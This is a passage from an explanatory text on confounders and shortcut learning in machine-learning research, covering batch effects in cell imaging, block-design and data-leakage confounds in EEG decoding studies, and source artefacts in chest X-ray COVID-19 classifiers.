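Venugopalan and colleagues treat cell density as a confounder, but it could have been an effect of the disease. The difference in density would be an artefact if technicians had put more cells of one type into the wells, but a real effect if the mutation had killed neurons. Measuring that effect would not require a neural network. The heatmaps link empty areas to the normal cells, which fits poorly with the mutation having killed neurons. Counting the cells at both the start and the end would help to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers could also vary the starting number at random, so that it no longer indicated the type of cell.

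Cell counts are also predictive in drug research. Seal, Dee and colleagues (2026), in *Counting cells can accurately predict small-molecule bioactivity benchmarks*, re-examined benchmarks in which models use Cell Painting images to predict how a chemical will behave in other laboratory tests. On a benchmark of 209 tests, cell count alone had an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for a neural network given the full set of measurements from the images and 0.73 for one trained on the images themselves.

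The main reason was that many of the tests measured whether a chemical stops tumour cells from growing. Counting cells is a legitimate way to predict that, so the count is not an artefact here. But a high average does not prove that a model detects subtler changes. In 66 tests of specific proteins, cell count reached an AUC above 0.8 on only one, and the best image model on eleven. Seal and colleagues recommend always reporting a model based on cell count for comparison.

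### What a plate layout can separate

Researchers can assign cell lines to wells at random to keep position from becoming a clue to disease. With few lines, though, chance often produces an uneven layout. If 12 patient lines and 12 healthy lines are assigned at random to 24 wells, with 12 wells on each side of the plate, at least eight patient lines will end up on the same side in about 22% of layouts. Using several random layouts would even this out. So would a form of blocking in which researchers place six patient lines on each side and randomise within that limit.

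Gindullin and Francisco Rodríguez add that a purely random layout can put copies of the same sample next to each other or leave large areas without control wells. Their program spreads the copies as far apart as possible. *easyplater* (Taylor and Fletcher, 2025) presents software for keeping plate position from being confounded with several clinical variables at once.

Large screens often don't randomise the positions of compounds on plates. *A statistical framework for high-content phenotypic profiling using cellular feature distributions* calls random placement ideal but impractical with hundreds or thousands of compounds. Many laboratories keep each compound in the same position on every copy of a plate, which completely confounds compound with position.

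When each donor's cells come from only one laboratory, no plate layout can separate disease from source laboratory, because the layout only determines which well each cell line goes into. Among the 24 paired lines in the SMA study, Cramér's V between disease and laboratory was 0.92, close to its maximum of 1. Only a different choice of donors could lower that figure.

### A redesigned study of Parkinson's disease

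Several of the same researchers took this into account in a later study of Parkinson's disease, *Integrating deep learning and unbiased automated high-content screening* (Schiff, Migliori and colleagues, 2022). The study used skin cells from 91 people, all collected by one organisation in a standardised way. Five of them had given a second sample years later, which brought the total to 96 cell lines. That number fitted the plate layout exactly, so every plate could hold every line.

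The researchers alternated patient and healthy cell lines across the plate and put the matched pairs in random order. They drew three random orders and chose the one in which position and other nuisance variables predicted the disease least well. A second layout moved lines from the edge towards the centre. They made four batches of twelve plates, half with each layout, and robots did most of the cell growing and staining.

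A classifier trained on three batches with one layout identified cell lines in the fourth batch, which had the other layout, with 91% accuracy, against about 1% by chance. Position and batch can't explain this, so cells from different lines really do look different. A disease classifier could therefore learn to recognise individual donors instead of the disease, so it needs to be tested on new donors.

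On new donors, the best classifier separated patients from healthy people with an average AUC of 0.79. Cell counts and growth rates did not differ significantly between the groups. This is much better evidence than the SMA result, but medication is another possible confounder. All but five of the patients were taking medication for Parkinson's disease when they gave their samples, and Schiff and colleagues could not rule out that it affected the cells. Medication, like the source laboratory, is fixed for each donor, so no plate layout can separate its effect from that of the disease.

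The AUC of 0.79 also excludes eight patients with a mutation in the gene GBA. For these patients, most folds had AUCs well below 0.5, and Schiff and colleagues found no clear cause. All the cells came from one organisation, so with so few donors a classifier can do worse than chance for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. This is a further reason not to read too much into the single bad fold in the SMA study.

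### Batch effects in large collections

Newer collections contain far more images, but batch effects are still a serious problem. *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) cites RxRx1, a collection used to test whether models can identify which gene researchers had altered in a cell. Early results exceeded 80% accuracy, but a later version that tested models on held-out batches gave about 40%. Some of that drop may reflect the difficulty of unfamiliar batches, but the higher figure was a poor guide to accuracy on new experiments.

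Hayir and colleagues compared several image encoders, along with CellProfiler, an older program that measures features such as cell size and texture. They started with images of cells treated with one compound and searched for other compounds that act the same way. All the methods did worse when the matches came from other batches, and worst when they came from other laboratories. Across laboratories, fewer than 5% of the searches gave a statistically significant result, and chance alone would produce about that many.

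Matching images of the same compound was easier. On a set of about 300 compounds, even the weakest methods did roughly ten times better than chance when the matching image had to come from a different position on the plate, but their accuracy was still only about 3%. On this set, changing the plate position reduced accuracy more than changing the laboratory did.

Results from the largest public collection of this kind are more hopeful. *JUMP Cell Painting chemical dataset* (Chandrasekaran, Seal and colleagues, 2026) covers 115,796 compounds tested across 12 laboratories. Reproducibility was 34% lower than in data from a single laboratory, and compounds with the same biological target often produced similar images. The two results are compatible, because two laboratories can agree fairly well on one compound's effect but still differ too much for anyone to match it to a different compound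 with a similar effect.

A model may also need to learn very little biology to score highly on these collections. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, tested untrained networks with random weights. In a considerable share of their tests, these networks and other simple baselines did about as well as leading models. The scores in those tests must therefore depend largely on simple properties such as brightness and texture. Differences in these properties could be artefacts, but a drug can also change how brightly a cell is stained.

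In some collections, the design makes it impossible to separate differences between cell lines from differences between plates. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) examines 104,904 images from the Human Protein Atlas, which maps where proteins are found in cells. The images come from 1,457 plates and 35 cell lines, with essentially one cell line per plate, so any comparison between lines is also a comparison between plates. Each line has about 40 plates, so a test on held-out plates could detect a model that relies on the peculiarities of individual plates, but not one that relies on something all the plates of one line have in common.

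Researchers often try to remove batch effects computationally after an experiment. Arevalo and colleagues compared ten methods on the JUMP data. Several worked reasonably well on data for 302 compounds from three laboratories that used the same model of microscope, but none was adequate for some 82,000 compounds from five laboratories that used three kinds of microscope. They add that biological patterns can survive strong batch effects as long as the batch is not confounded with what the researchers want to study.

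Correcting for where the cells came from would not fix the problem in the SMA study. Only one patient's cells came from Coriell, so subtracting the average difference between Columbia and Coriell cells would also subtract most of any difference between patients and healthy people.

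## Brain recordings: object class confounded with recording time

The SMA study put every cell line in both batches, so batch was unrelated to disease. Brain-recording experiments require the same balancing on a scale of minutes, because the recordings change enough within one session for a classifier to identify when each part was made.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signals are only millionths of a volt, and each electrode picks up a mixture from many brain regions, eye movements and tense muscles. To study vision, researchers show a person a series of pictures and cut the recording into short pieces called trials, one per picture. They then train a classifier to predict from each trial what the person was looking at.

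EEG readings also drift as the skin's electrical properties and the electrodes' contact with the scalp change, and as the person gets tired or bored. These changes take seconds or minutes, so trials recorded close together look alike whatever the pictures showed.

Researchers can present pictures in a block design, with pictures of the same class shown in a row, or mix the classes in random order. Neuroscientists often prefer blocks because they give a stronger signal and steadier responses, and they normally spread each condition over several blocks. If each class has only one block, class is completely confounded with recording time.

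### Forty classes in forty blocks

In 2017, Concetto Spampinato, Simone Palazzo and colleagues published an experiment with 40 ImageNet classes, such as pandas, pizzas and grand pianos, and 50 pictures of each. Six people watched all 2,000 pictures, at half a second per picture, while 128 electrodes recorded their brain activity. They saw all the pictures of a class in a single 25-second block, followed by a blank screen for 10 seconds, and could rest after every ten classes.

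A recurrent network, which processes a recording one moment at a time, identified the class of the picture in 82.9% of test trials, against a chance level of 2.5%. The researchers compared this with an earlier study that had reached 29% accuracy with 12 classes. They described their result as "reading the mind", and used the network's output to help a computer classify ordinary pictures.

They had grouped the data by picture rather than by block, keeping all six people's responses to a picture on the same side of the train-test split. With 80% of the pictures in the training set, each test trial had about 40 training trials from the same person and the same 25-second block. The nearest trial of any other class was at least ten seconds away. A classifier could therefore get the class right by recognising the block.

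### How Li and colleagues tested the result

In 2020, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, by Li, Johansen and colleagues, argued that the network had relied on when the recordings were made rather than on the object class. They ran the released code on the released recordings and got about 93% accuracy, slightly above the published figure. Other classifiers also did well, including one that did not use the order of events within a trial. Accuracy stayed high even when a classifier received only one reading from each electrode, taken at a random moment while the picture was on screen. Data from just eight electrodes gave higher accuracy than all the earlier studies had reported.

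The brain's response to a picture changes from one tenth of a second to the next, so a classifier that relied on it should have trouble classifying a reading from an unknown moment. A cue present at every moment is more likely to be a steady state that lasted the whole block.

Li and colleagues then recorded six new people, showing them the same 2,000 pictures once in random order and at least once in blocks. They reproduced the high accuracy with blocks, but every classifier fell to chance with random order. They found the same pattern with short film clips of 12 activities. The people, pictures, equipment and classifiers were the same in both conditions, so the order of presentation caused the difference in accuracy. Mixing the classes breaks the link between class and time, but it may also weaken people's responses to the pictures, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

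To isolate the effect of time, Li and colleagues relabelled the randomised recordings, which consisted of 40 blocks of 50 mixed pictures. They gave each block its own arbitrary label, shared by all its trials. The labels were unrelated to what the pictures showed, so a classifier relying on visual responses would score about 2.5%. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the unfiltered recordings. After filtering to remove slow changes, a small convolutional network, the 1D CNN, still averaged 53.3% across the six people. This shows that EEG can contain enough information about time to produce scores like those of 2017. The 2017 recordings may have contained less, since another laboratory made them with different equipment and shorter sessions.

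Another test used the 2017 recordings. Filters can separate slow changes in voltage from fast ones by their frequency, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The 2017 paper described a filter that kept only 14 to 71 Hz, but its authors later told Li and colleagues that they had not applied it. When Li and colleagues removed frequencies below 14 Hz and reran the original network, accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. When they removed only those below 5 Hz, it fell to 29.7%, so most of the score had depended on very slow changes.

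The remaining 30% may not come from vision. A filter removes slow changes in voltage, but not slow changes in the strength of fast activity. If someone's jaw muscles are tenser during one block than the next, the extra muscle activity can pass through the filter and identify the block. The 53.3% in the relabelling test was also measured after filtering, so some information about recording time survives the filter.

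A fairer split would keep whole blocks out of the training set. Each person in the 2017 experiment saw each class in only one block, so this requires testing on a new person. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. This result alone is weak evidence of confounding, because brains, heads and electrode positions differ between people, so a classifier may fail on a new person even if it has learned something real about vision.

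They therefore recorded one of their own participants in three runs with a block design, and trained and tested on different runs. When both runs showed the classes in the same order, accuracy was well below the usual level but still above chance on unfiltered data, and at chance on filtered data. When the order differed, accuracy was at chance. Class order should not affect the accuracy of a classifier that recognised the classes, but a repeated order would help one that relied on drift if the person's state changed in a similar way in each run.

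This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it involves only one person and Li and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they filtered the data with the different order. They imply in their overview that they did not, but state in their detailed description that they did. If they did, the result adds little, because filtering alone had already brought accuracy on the runs with the same order down to chance.

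Finally, Li and colleagues tested the claim that brain signals could help a computer to see. Spampinato and colleagues had trained a model to translate an image classifier's output into the 128-number codes that their EEG network produced, and then used the translated codes to classify new pictures. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG codes with random ones, drawing one code for each class and adding noise to make a separate version for every picture and person. On 30 classes from another image collection, the translated random codes gave 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the image classifier's own output.

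Any codes that separate the classes will therefore work, so success with the EEG codes is not evidence that they contained useful information from the brain. This criticism would apply even if the pictures had appeared in random order, but we can't conclude from it whether EEG contains visual information.

### Palazzo and colleagues' reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accept in their reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, that they used unfiltered recordings by mistake and that drift inflated the 82.9%. They deny that drift explains the whole result.

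They filtered the 2017 recordings and tested four networks on different frequency ranges. The best results came from the 55 to 95 Hz range, where their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8% and the original network scored 21.8%. They argue that activity this fast is unlikely to reflect slow drift, and that other research links it to attention and perception. This argument covers drift in voltage but not slow changes in the strength of fast activity.

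Palazzo and colleagues used the blank screens between blocks as a more direct test. If the networks recognised time, they should assign a blank period to the class shown just before or just after it. Either answer counts as correct, so chance is two in 40, or 5%. The four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, which the researchers take as a sign that traces of time contribute very little.

This test is a good idea, but it may not be able to detect drift. A blank screen puts the brain in a different state from a rapid series of pictures, and people may use the pause to blink or move, so a network that recognised blocks perfectly might still fail on the gaps between them. Palazzo and colleagues report the test only for filtered recordings. They could have checked whether it detects drift by running it on the unfiltered ones, where both sides agree that drift inflated accuracy.

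They also repeated the randomised experiment with six people and 25 pictures per class, in a single session of about 11.5 minutes. With the true classes as labels, all four networks scored at chance, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. With block labels, they scored between 5.1% and 11.4%, at most nine points above the 2.5% that Palazzo and colleagues use as the chance level. The true inflation may be smaller, because 1,000 pictures in blocks of 50 make only 20 blocks, and chance was therefore 5% if each block had its own label.

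The inflation was larger when they copied Li and colleagues' filter, which keeps 14 to 70 Hz:

| Recordings and network | Trained on | Block design, true classes | Random order, block labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 1D CNN | each person separately | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, 1D CNN | each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, 1D CNN | all six people together | 26.9% | 15.5% |
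| Palazzo and colleagues, EEG-ChannelNet | each person separately | 22.0% | 8.9% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, EEG-ChannelNet | all six people together | 40.5% | 15.8% |

In Li and colleagues' recordings, made-up block labels were as easy to predict as real classes, as expected if the network used only recording time. In Palazzo and colleagues' recordings, real classes shown in blocks were much easier to predict than block labels. This difference is their best evidence that something besides drift helped the network, and Li and colleagues' experiments don't explain it.

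Palazzo and colleagues blame the difference on how Li and colleagues ran their sessions. Li's participants watched pictures for over 23 minutes with no reported break, compared with about four minutes at a time in 2017. Attention can fade measurably within eight minutes, especially when people have nothing to do but watch. Someone who is daydreaming or looking away may produce little response to the pictures, leaving a recording that is mostly drift. The 2017 team used an eye tracker to check where people looked, but Li and colleagues report no such check.

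To support this, Palazzo and colleagues compare how far the 1D CNN exceeded chance in sessions of different lengths. The excess was 4.4 points for sessions of about 4 minutes, 17.1 for 11 minutes, 50.3 for 23 minutes and 61.9 for 28 minutes. It rises with session length, but the two short sessions come from one laboratory and the two long ones from the other. The 4-minute figure also comes from the blank-screen test, while the others come from relabelling. Session length could well matter, but its effect can't be estimated from these four figures.

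They also object to showing pictures in random order without pauses. The brain is still responding to one picture when the next appears, so the responses overlap. Researchers who mix classes usually leave a blank interval of varying length between pictures. People may also think less about what they see when the classes are mixed than when 50 dogs in a row make the class obvious.

Their remaining objection is to training a separate classifier for each person, since drift differs between people and a network trained on everyone should have to rely on patterns that people share. In the table, pooling everyone's data raised EEG-ChannelNet's accuracy on the block design from 22.0% to 40.5%, but also raised its accuracy on meaningless block labels from 8.9% to 15.8%. The inflated 82.9% came from pooled data too, so pooling does not prevent a network from using drift.

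Palazzo and colleagues respond to the random codes by saying they never claimed that EEG codes improve image classification. Their own accuracy had fallen slightly, from 92.6% to 89.7%. They add that the translation can only work if the EEG network's codes separate the classes, so the network must have learned something from the recordings. That is true, but it could have learned the time of each block, because time also separates the classes in those recordings.

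### What is still in dispute

Both sides now agree that drift inflated the 82.9% accuracy, and both got only chance accuracy when they showed a few thousand pictures or fewer in random order. They disagree about the roughly 49% accuracy that remains after filtering.

The relabelling test in Palazzo and colleagues' replication may underestimate how much the timing of the recordings raised accuracy in 2017. The original participants saw the 40 classes in four sessions of ten, with a rest between sessions. A network that could identify only the session, perhaps because the person had relaxed or the cap had moved, could guess among ten classes instead of 40 and get 10% right. The replication had only one session, so its test could not measure this effect.

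No new analysis of the 2017 recordings can separate the effect of object class from that of recording time, because each person saw each class in only one block. A better experiment would show every class in several short blocks, in a different order each time, and test the classifier on whole blocks left out of training. Li and colleagues' runs with different orders came closest to this, but they were long and involved only one person.

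In 2021, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues answered some of the objections with a much larger experiment, reported in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. The experiment continues Li and colleagues' work and involves four of the same researchers, so it is not an independent check. Ahmed and colleagues write that the EEG signal "encodes a clock", and list 21 later works that used the 2017 recordings.

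### Forty thousand pictures in random order

One man viewed 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions between August 2019 and January 2020. The classes were those of the 2017 experiment, except that a general watch class replaced digital watches. Ahmed and colleagues divided the pictures into 100 runs of 400, with exactly ten pictures of each class in every run, and shuffled the order within each run. Every class was therefore equally frequent in every run and session, so knowing the run or session does not help a classifier identify the class.

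This also made an ordinary random split safe from the timing confound. Trials recorded seconds apart could be split between the training and test sets and still resemble each other, but that resemblance would not help a classifier predict the class.

Each picture stayed on screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, which largely answers the objection about overlapping responses. Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the recordings from the back of the head in every run and found the normal response to a picture appearing each time, so the man was evidently looking. He took a break after about every three runs. But each run lasted 20 minutes, far longer than Palazzo and colleagues recommend, and the analysis again covered a single person.

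Ahmed and colleagues tried eight classifiers, each trained on four fifths of the trials and tested on the rest:

| Classifier | Accuracy (chance 2.5%) |
|---|---|
| EEGNet, a compact convolutional network | 7.0% |
| 1D CNN | 5.1% |
| Support vector machine | 5.0% |
| EEG-ChannelNet | 2.5% |
| SyncNet | 2.5% |
| Simple two-layer network | 2.5% |
| The recurrent network of 2017 | 2.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.1% |

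With 40,000 test trials in total, chance would very rarely produce a score above 2.8%, so the top three classifiers had detected a real but weak signal. EEG-ChannelNet, which had scored 48.8% on the filtered block recordings, detected no signal.

EEGNet's score rose from 3.8% with 100 pictures per class to 7.4% with 500, but was 7.0% with all 1,000. Discarding the 2% of trials with the most interference from movement and muscles raised the score for all 1,000 only to 7.3%.

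If 100 pictures per class give an accuracy of 3.8%, an experiment with 25 or 50 could easily miss a real visual signal, so the chance-level results in both laboratories are weak evidence that no signal was there. But a signal that weak can't explain an accuracy of 49% from 50 pictures per class and person. For vision to account for most of the 49%, showing the classes in blocks would have to strengthen the brain's response enormously. Palazzo and colleagues believe that blocks do strengthen it, but nobody has measured by how much in a design that separates class from time.

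Ahmed and colleagues go further and call the task infeasible with current standard methods, but their own results give reason for caution about that claim. In a preliminary version of the study, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) tested five classifiers on the same recordings, and the best scored 5.1%. Testing three more raised the best score to 7.0% without new data.

### The same picture in training and test

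Random order removes the link between class and time, but a careless split into training and test sets can still inflate the results. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines a popular set of recordings from Stanford University. Ten people each viewed 72 pictures 72 times, in random order. The pictures belonged to six classes, such as human faces, animal bodies and fruit.

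Most researchers who used these recordings split the trials at random. A classifier then trains on about 65 of a person's responses to a particular photograph and is tested on the others. It can learn to recognise the response to that photograph, perhaps from the photograph's brightness or shape, without learning what faces or fruit have in common. Kilgallen and colleagues found that 18 of the 19 studies that used the recordings to identify classes tested their classifiers this way. PlantVillage has the same problem when different photographs of one leaf fall on both sides of a split.

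They measured the effect in eight models from the affected studies. They tested each trained model on new responses to pictures from its training set and on responses to pictures outside that set. Accuracy was 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points higher on the training pictures. The best model scored 51.3% on training pictures and 43.3% on new ones, where chance is 16.7%. Most of its accuracy therefore carried over to new pictures, which was not true of the 2017 result.

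Kilgallen and colleagues then made up twelve meaningless categories by putting one picture from each real class into every category. A face, a body and a piece of fruit chosen this way have nothing in common, so no classifier should be able to recognise the category of a new picture. On familiar pictures, the best model nevertheless scored 19.5%, more than twice the chance level of 8.3%. On new pictures, all eight models scored between 8.2% and 8.8%. A researcher using the usual split, which tests models on familiar pictures, could therefore have wrongly concluded that the brain distinguishes these categories.

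Like Li and colleagues' block-label test, this one replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that keep the suspected cue but remove the intended signal. The problem is easier to fix here, because researchers can keep all responses to a picture together in either the training set or the test set without recording new data.

Kilgallen and colleagues' results don't fully support their further claim that the progress reported since the original Stanford study appears to vanish once the confound is removed. On new pictures, the original study's method scored 35.4%, while the newer models scored between 39.8% and 43.3%. The newer models' lead disappears or shrinks to a few points only if one compares their scores on new pictures with the original method's score on familiar ones.

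### Handwriting and listening

The same mistakes have turned up in studies where people write or listen. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, reviewed attempts to tell from EEG which letter a person is writing. They found two studies with a block design, in which people wrote all examples of one letter together. In one of these, the classifier mostly confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than letters that need similar hand movements. This would be expected if people had written the letters in alphabetical order and the classifier had learned when each was recorded. The evidence is indirect because it depends on the letters having been written in that order.

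Eye movements, like recording time, can be an unintended cue in this field. In a study with a reported accuracy of 94%, people wrote the characters of "HELLO, WORLD!" in a row of boxes while looking at the tablet. Ravishankar and colleagues reached 85.6% using only the part of the signal that came from horizontal eye movements. When they trained a classifier on the letter L from the first word and tested it on the L from the second, it did no better than chance, although the hand makes the same movement for both.

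The researchers then collected more than 8,500 trials from four people, using the letters L, V, O and W. The participants looked at a screen and could not see what they wrote. The letters came in a pseudo-random order in which every four trials contained each letter once, and the researchers kept training and test trials in separate stretches of time. EEGNet identified 41.3% of the letters, against 25% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 32.4% when it was not given the exact time the hand started to move, and to 28.8% when people only imagined writing.

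Studies of listening have a similar problem with long trials. A person hears two people talking at once, one on each side, and attends to one of them for the whole trial. A classifier then predicts the attended side from a few seconds of EEG. If the training and test sets both contain parts of the same trial, the classifier can predict the side correctly just by recognising the trial.

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *CoupleFlow*, retested three recent classifiers of this kind. They first used the last tenth of each trial as the test set, and then held out whole trials with speech that was not in the training set. These are the results on five seconds of EEG, where chance is about 50%:

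| Recordings | Test on the last part of each trial | Test on new trials with new speech |
|---|---|---|
| DTU (Denmark) | 67–71% | 51–55% |
| ESAA (Mandarin speech) | 86–89% | 59–62% |
| KU Leuven, 255 electrodes | 98–100% | 40–46% |

Accuracy on the new trials was about the same with one second of EEG as with five. A classifier that tracked attention should improve with more EEG, so Alavi and Williamson conclude that these classifiers had mostly learned to recognise trials. On a fourth set of recordings, the classifiers still scored 69–71% on new trials, possibly because they detected eye movements towards the speaker or brain activity related to attention.

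Holding out whole trials means that the test data differ from the training data in both trial and speech, but further tests suggest that the trial matters more. Splitting within trials inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points for some of Alavi and Williamson's earlier decoders. Splitting by trial, but allowing the same stories in the training and test data, added at most two points on the two sets of recordings that they checked.

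Their own decoder avoids the problem by comparing the EEG with the sound of each voice and choosing the voice that the brain activity follows more closely over time. On new speech, it scored 76%, 78% and 69% on the three sets in the table. Its score fell to chance, as expected, when they gave it EEG from a different trial.

### Identifying pictures shown in quick succession

Recent work on pictures is more encouraging about EEG than the 7.0% result from 2021. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (Ripoll, Andres and colleagues, 2026) used THINGS-EEG2, a set of recordings from ten people who saw a new picture every 0.2 seconds. Each person saw 16,540 training pictures four times each and 200 test pictures 80 times each. The test pictures show kinds of object that are absent from the training set, which rules out the repeated-stimulus confound. Each test picture also had different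 neighbours every time it appeared, so a model could not identify it from its place in the sequence.

The decoder converts one second of EEG into an embedding like those image encoders produce, then picks the test picture with the closest embedding. From a single showing, it chose the right picture out of 200 in 16.8% of trials, where chance is 0.5%. The best earlier method that Ripoll and colleagues tested scored 14.1%. Averaging all 80 recordings of each picture cancelled much of the noise and raised the decoder's accuracy to 68.3%. Another published method has reached 80.0% on such averages.

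These scores are compatible with the 7.0% because the tasks differ. A decoder can use colours and layout to pick out one particular photograph, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' classifiers had to recognise what a thousand different photographs of watches have in common. The new decoder also benefits from an image encoder pretrained on a huge number of pictures. Testing such a decoder on the 40,000 randomised trials would show how much the earlier methods limited the result.

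One of Palazzo and colleagues' objections was that responses run together when pictures follow each other without a pause. In THINGS-EEG2, a one-second piece of EEG contains responses to five pictures, and Ripoll and colleagues identified all five at well above chance, even with a simple linear classifier. Overlap makes the task harder, but it does not erase the visual signal. The failures with random order in 2020 were probably due more to a lack of data than to overlap, since each person in THINGS-EEG2 contributed over 66,000 training trials, compared with 2,000 trials in Li and colleagues' experiment and 1,000 in Palazzo and colleagues' replication.

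## Chest X-rays: labels and scans that come from different sources

For many of the first datasets for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, researchers took scans of infected patients from journal articles and websites, and scans of other patients from a large existing hospital collection. Any difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the scans, therefore also separated the diagnoses, just as recording time separated the classes of picture in the 2017 EEG experiment.

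In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee point to six published studies with data of this kind. To reproduce the problem, they combined 408 X-rays from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of scans from articles and websites, with 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About three quarters of the GitHub scans showed patients with COVID-19, and none of the NIH scans did. They then trained a convolutional network on part of the data and tested it on the rest, with no patient's scans in both parts.

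### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers usually report results on medical images as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A model gives each scan a score, and its users choose a threshold above which they treat a scan as positive. The sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whose scans score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without it whose scans do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold.

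That area equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without the disease, with a tie counting as half. For a cue that is simply present or absent, the formula is short:

AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2.

The AUC stays the same if a disease becomes more common but the kinds of patient don't change. It depends on who the patients are, because severe disease is easier to distinguish from health than mild disease.

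### COVID-19 networks at other hospitals

DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis with a fuller version of the study, reports results for three datasets:

| Dataset | COVID-19 scans | Other scans | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| II | Several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | One Valencia hospital, different period | 0.995 | 0.70 |
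| III | As in Dataset II | Same hospitals and period as the COVID-19 scans | 0.79 | 0.80 |

For the last column, DeGrave and colleagues tested the network trained on Dataset I on Dataset II, and the other two networks on Dataset I. Guessing scores 0.5, so the Dataset I network lost about half its advantage over chance and the Dataset II network about 60%. Nine other network designs also did much worse on outside data, including three that other teams had built for COVID-19.

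The researchers had expected Dataset II to be safer because all its scans came from one region, Valencia. But it contained strong clues to the label, such as the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam passed from front to back in 58.1% of the COVID-19 scans and 4.7% of the others, so direction alone would give an AUC of (1 + 0.581 − 0.047) / 2, or 0.77. In Dataset I the association was reversed, with front-to-back beams in 26% of the GitHub scans and 40% of the NIH ones. A network that had learned this cue from Dataset II would do slightly worse than chance if it used the cue on Dataset I.

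Datasets II and III have the same COVID-19 scans and differ only in the scans of other patients. Dataset III is about a twentieth of the size, yet the network trained on it did better on outside data, scoring 0.80 against 0.70. Its score on its own sources also predicted that result well. This is strong evidence that taking the negatives from a separate source made the network trained on Dataset II generalise worse. The 0.80 may be too high, because the outside test was Dataset I, where source and diagnosis are confounded. Any cue that is associated with COVID-19 in both Dataset I and Dataset III could have raised the score.

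### Swapping the markers

Heatmaps of the networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the scan, the shoulders, arrows from published figures, and the letters or metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side. These side markers differed in style between sources.

To check that the networks used the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between scans. In one scan of a patient without COVID-19, a marker from a COVID-19 scan raised the network's estimated odds of the disease from about one in a million to even. The opposite swap, in a COVID-19 scan, lowered the odds from about 22,000:1 to about 80:1, so the network still rated COVID-19 as much more likely than not. In 20 randomly chosen scans with markers, swapping the markers changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Copying the shoulders to the top of the scan, where they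 usually appeared in COVID-19 scans, also raised the odds.

To remove the markers, the researchers cropped every scan to its central 75%, but the retrained networks did no better on outside data. The researchers suggest that several shortcuts carried much the same information, so a network that lost one could rely on another.

The developers of the original models had also looked at heatmaps, but they published only one to three each and reported no shortcuts. The models were still little used when better checks arrived. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason.

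### Without the lungs, and with nothing else

DeGrave describes a nuisance-only test in which Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the lungs and left only the borders of the scans. Models still performed well without the visible signs of COVID-19. Like Noyan's result with eight pixels, this shows only that a shortcut was available, but the marker swaps show that networks trained on whole scans used one.

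One might hope to solve the problem by doing the reverse and keeping only the lungs. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested this with the Name That Dataset task, using 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four collections, three American and one Spanish. They saved all the images as JPEGs with the same compression, resized them to the same dimensions and kept each patient on one side of the split. These are the scores of their best network, a ResNet50, where guessing would give about 25%:

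| What the network received | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Heart and lungs only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of organs and bones | 88.6% |
| Filled shapes of organs and bones | 86.6% |

Removing everything but the heart and lungs therefore leaves nearly all the information about the source. Some of it may come from processing, since two collections were converted from PNG files and the Spanish images were originally smaller. The outlines contain no lung texture, so they suggest that the patients also differ in build or posture. But a segmentation program drew the outlines and may have drawn them differently on images of different quality.

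A network that can recognise a scan's source doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for traits such as age and sex, citing earlier work in which models detected a trait that didn't always affect their predictions.

Some COVID-19 collections seem to have fewer traces linked to the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that were each built to detect one kind of trace. They could separate positive from negative scans by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still have other kinds of shortcuts.

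### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem before the pandemic. They used the same NIH scans, which date from 1992 to 2015, along with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana hospital network. The share of scans labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

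They trained one network on each of the two larger collections and one on both, and kept Indiana for testing. The table gives the AUCs:

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
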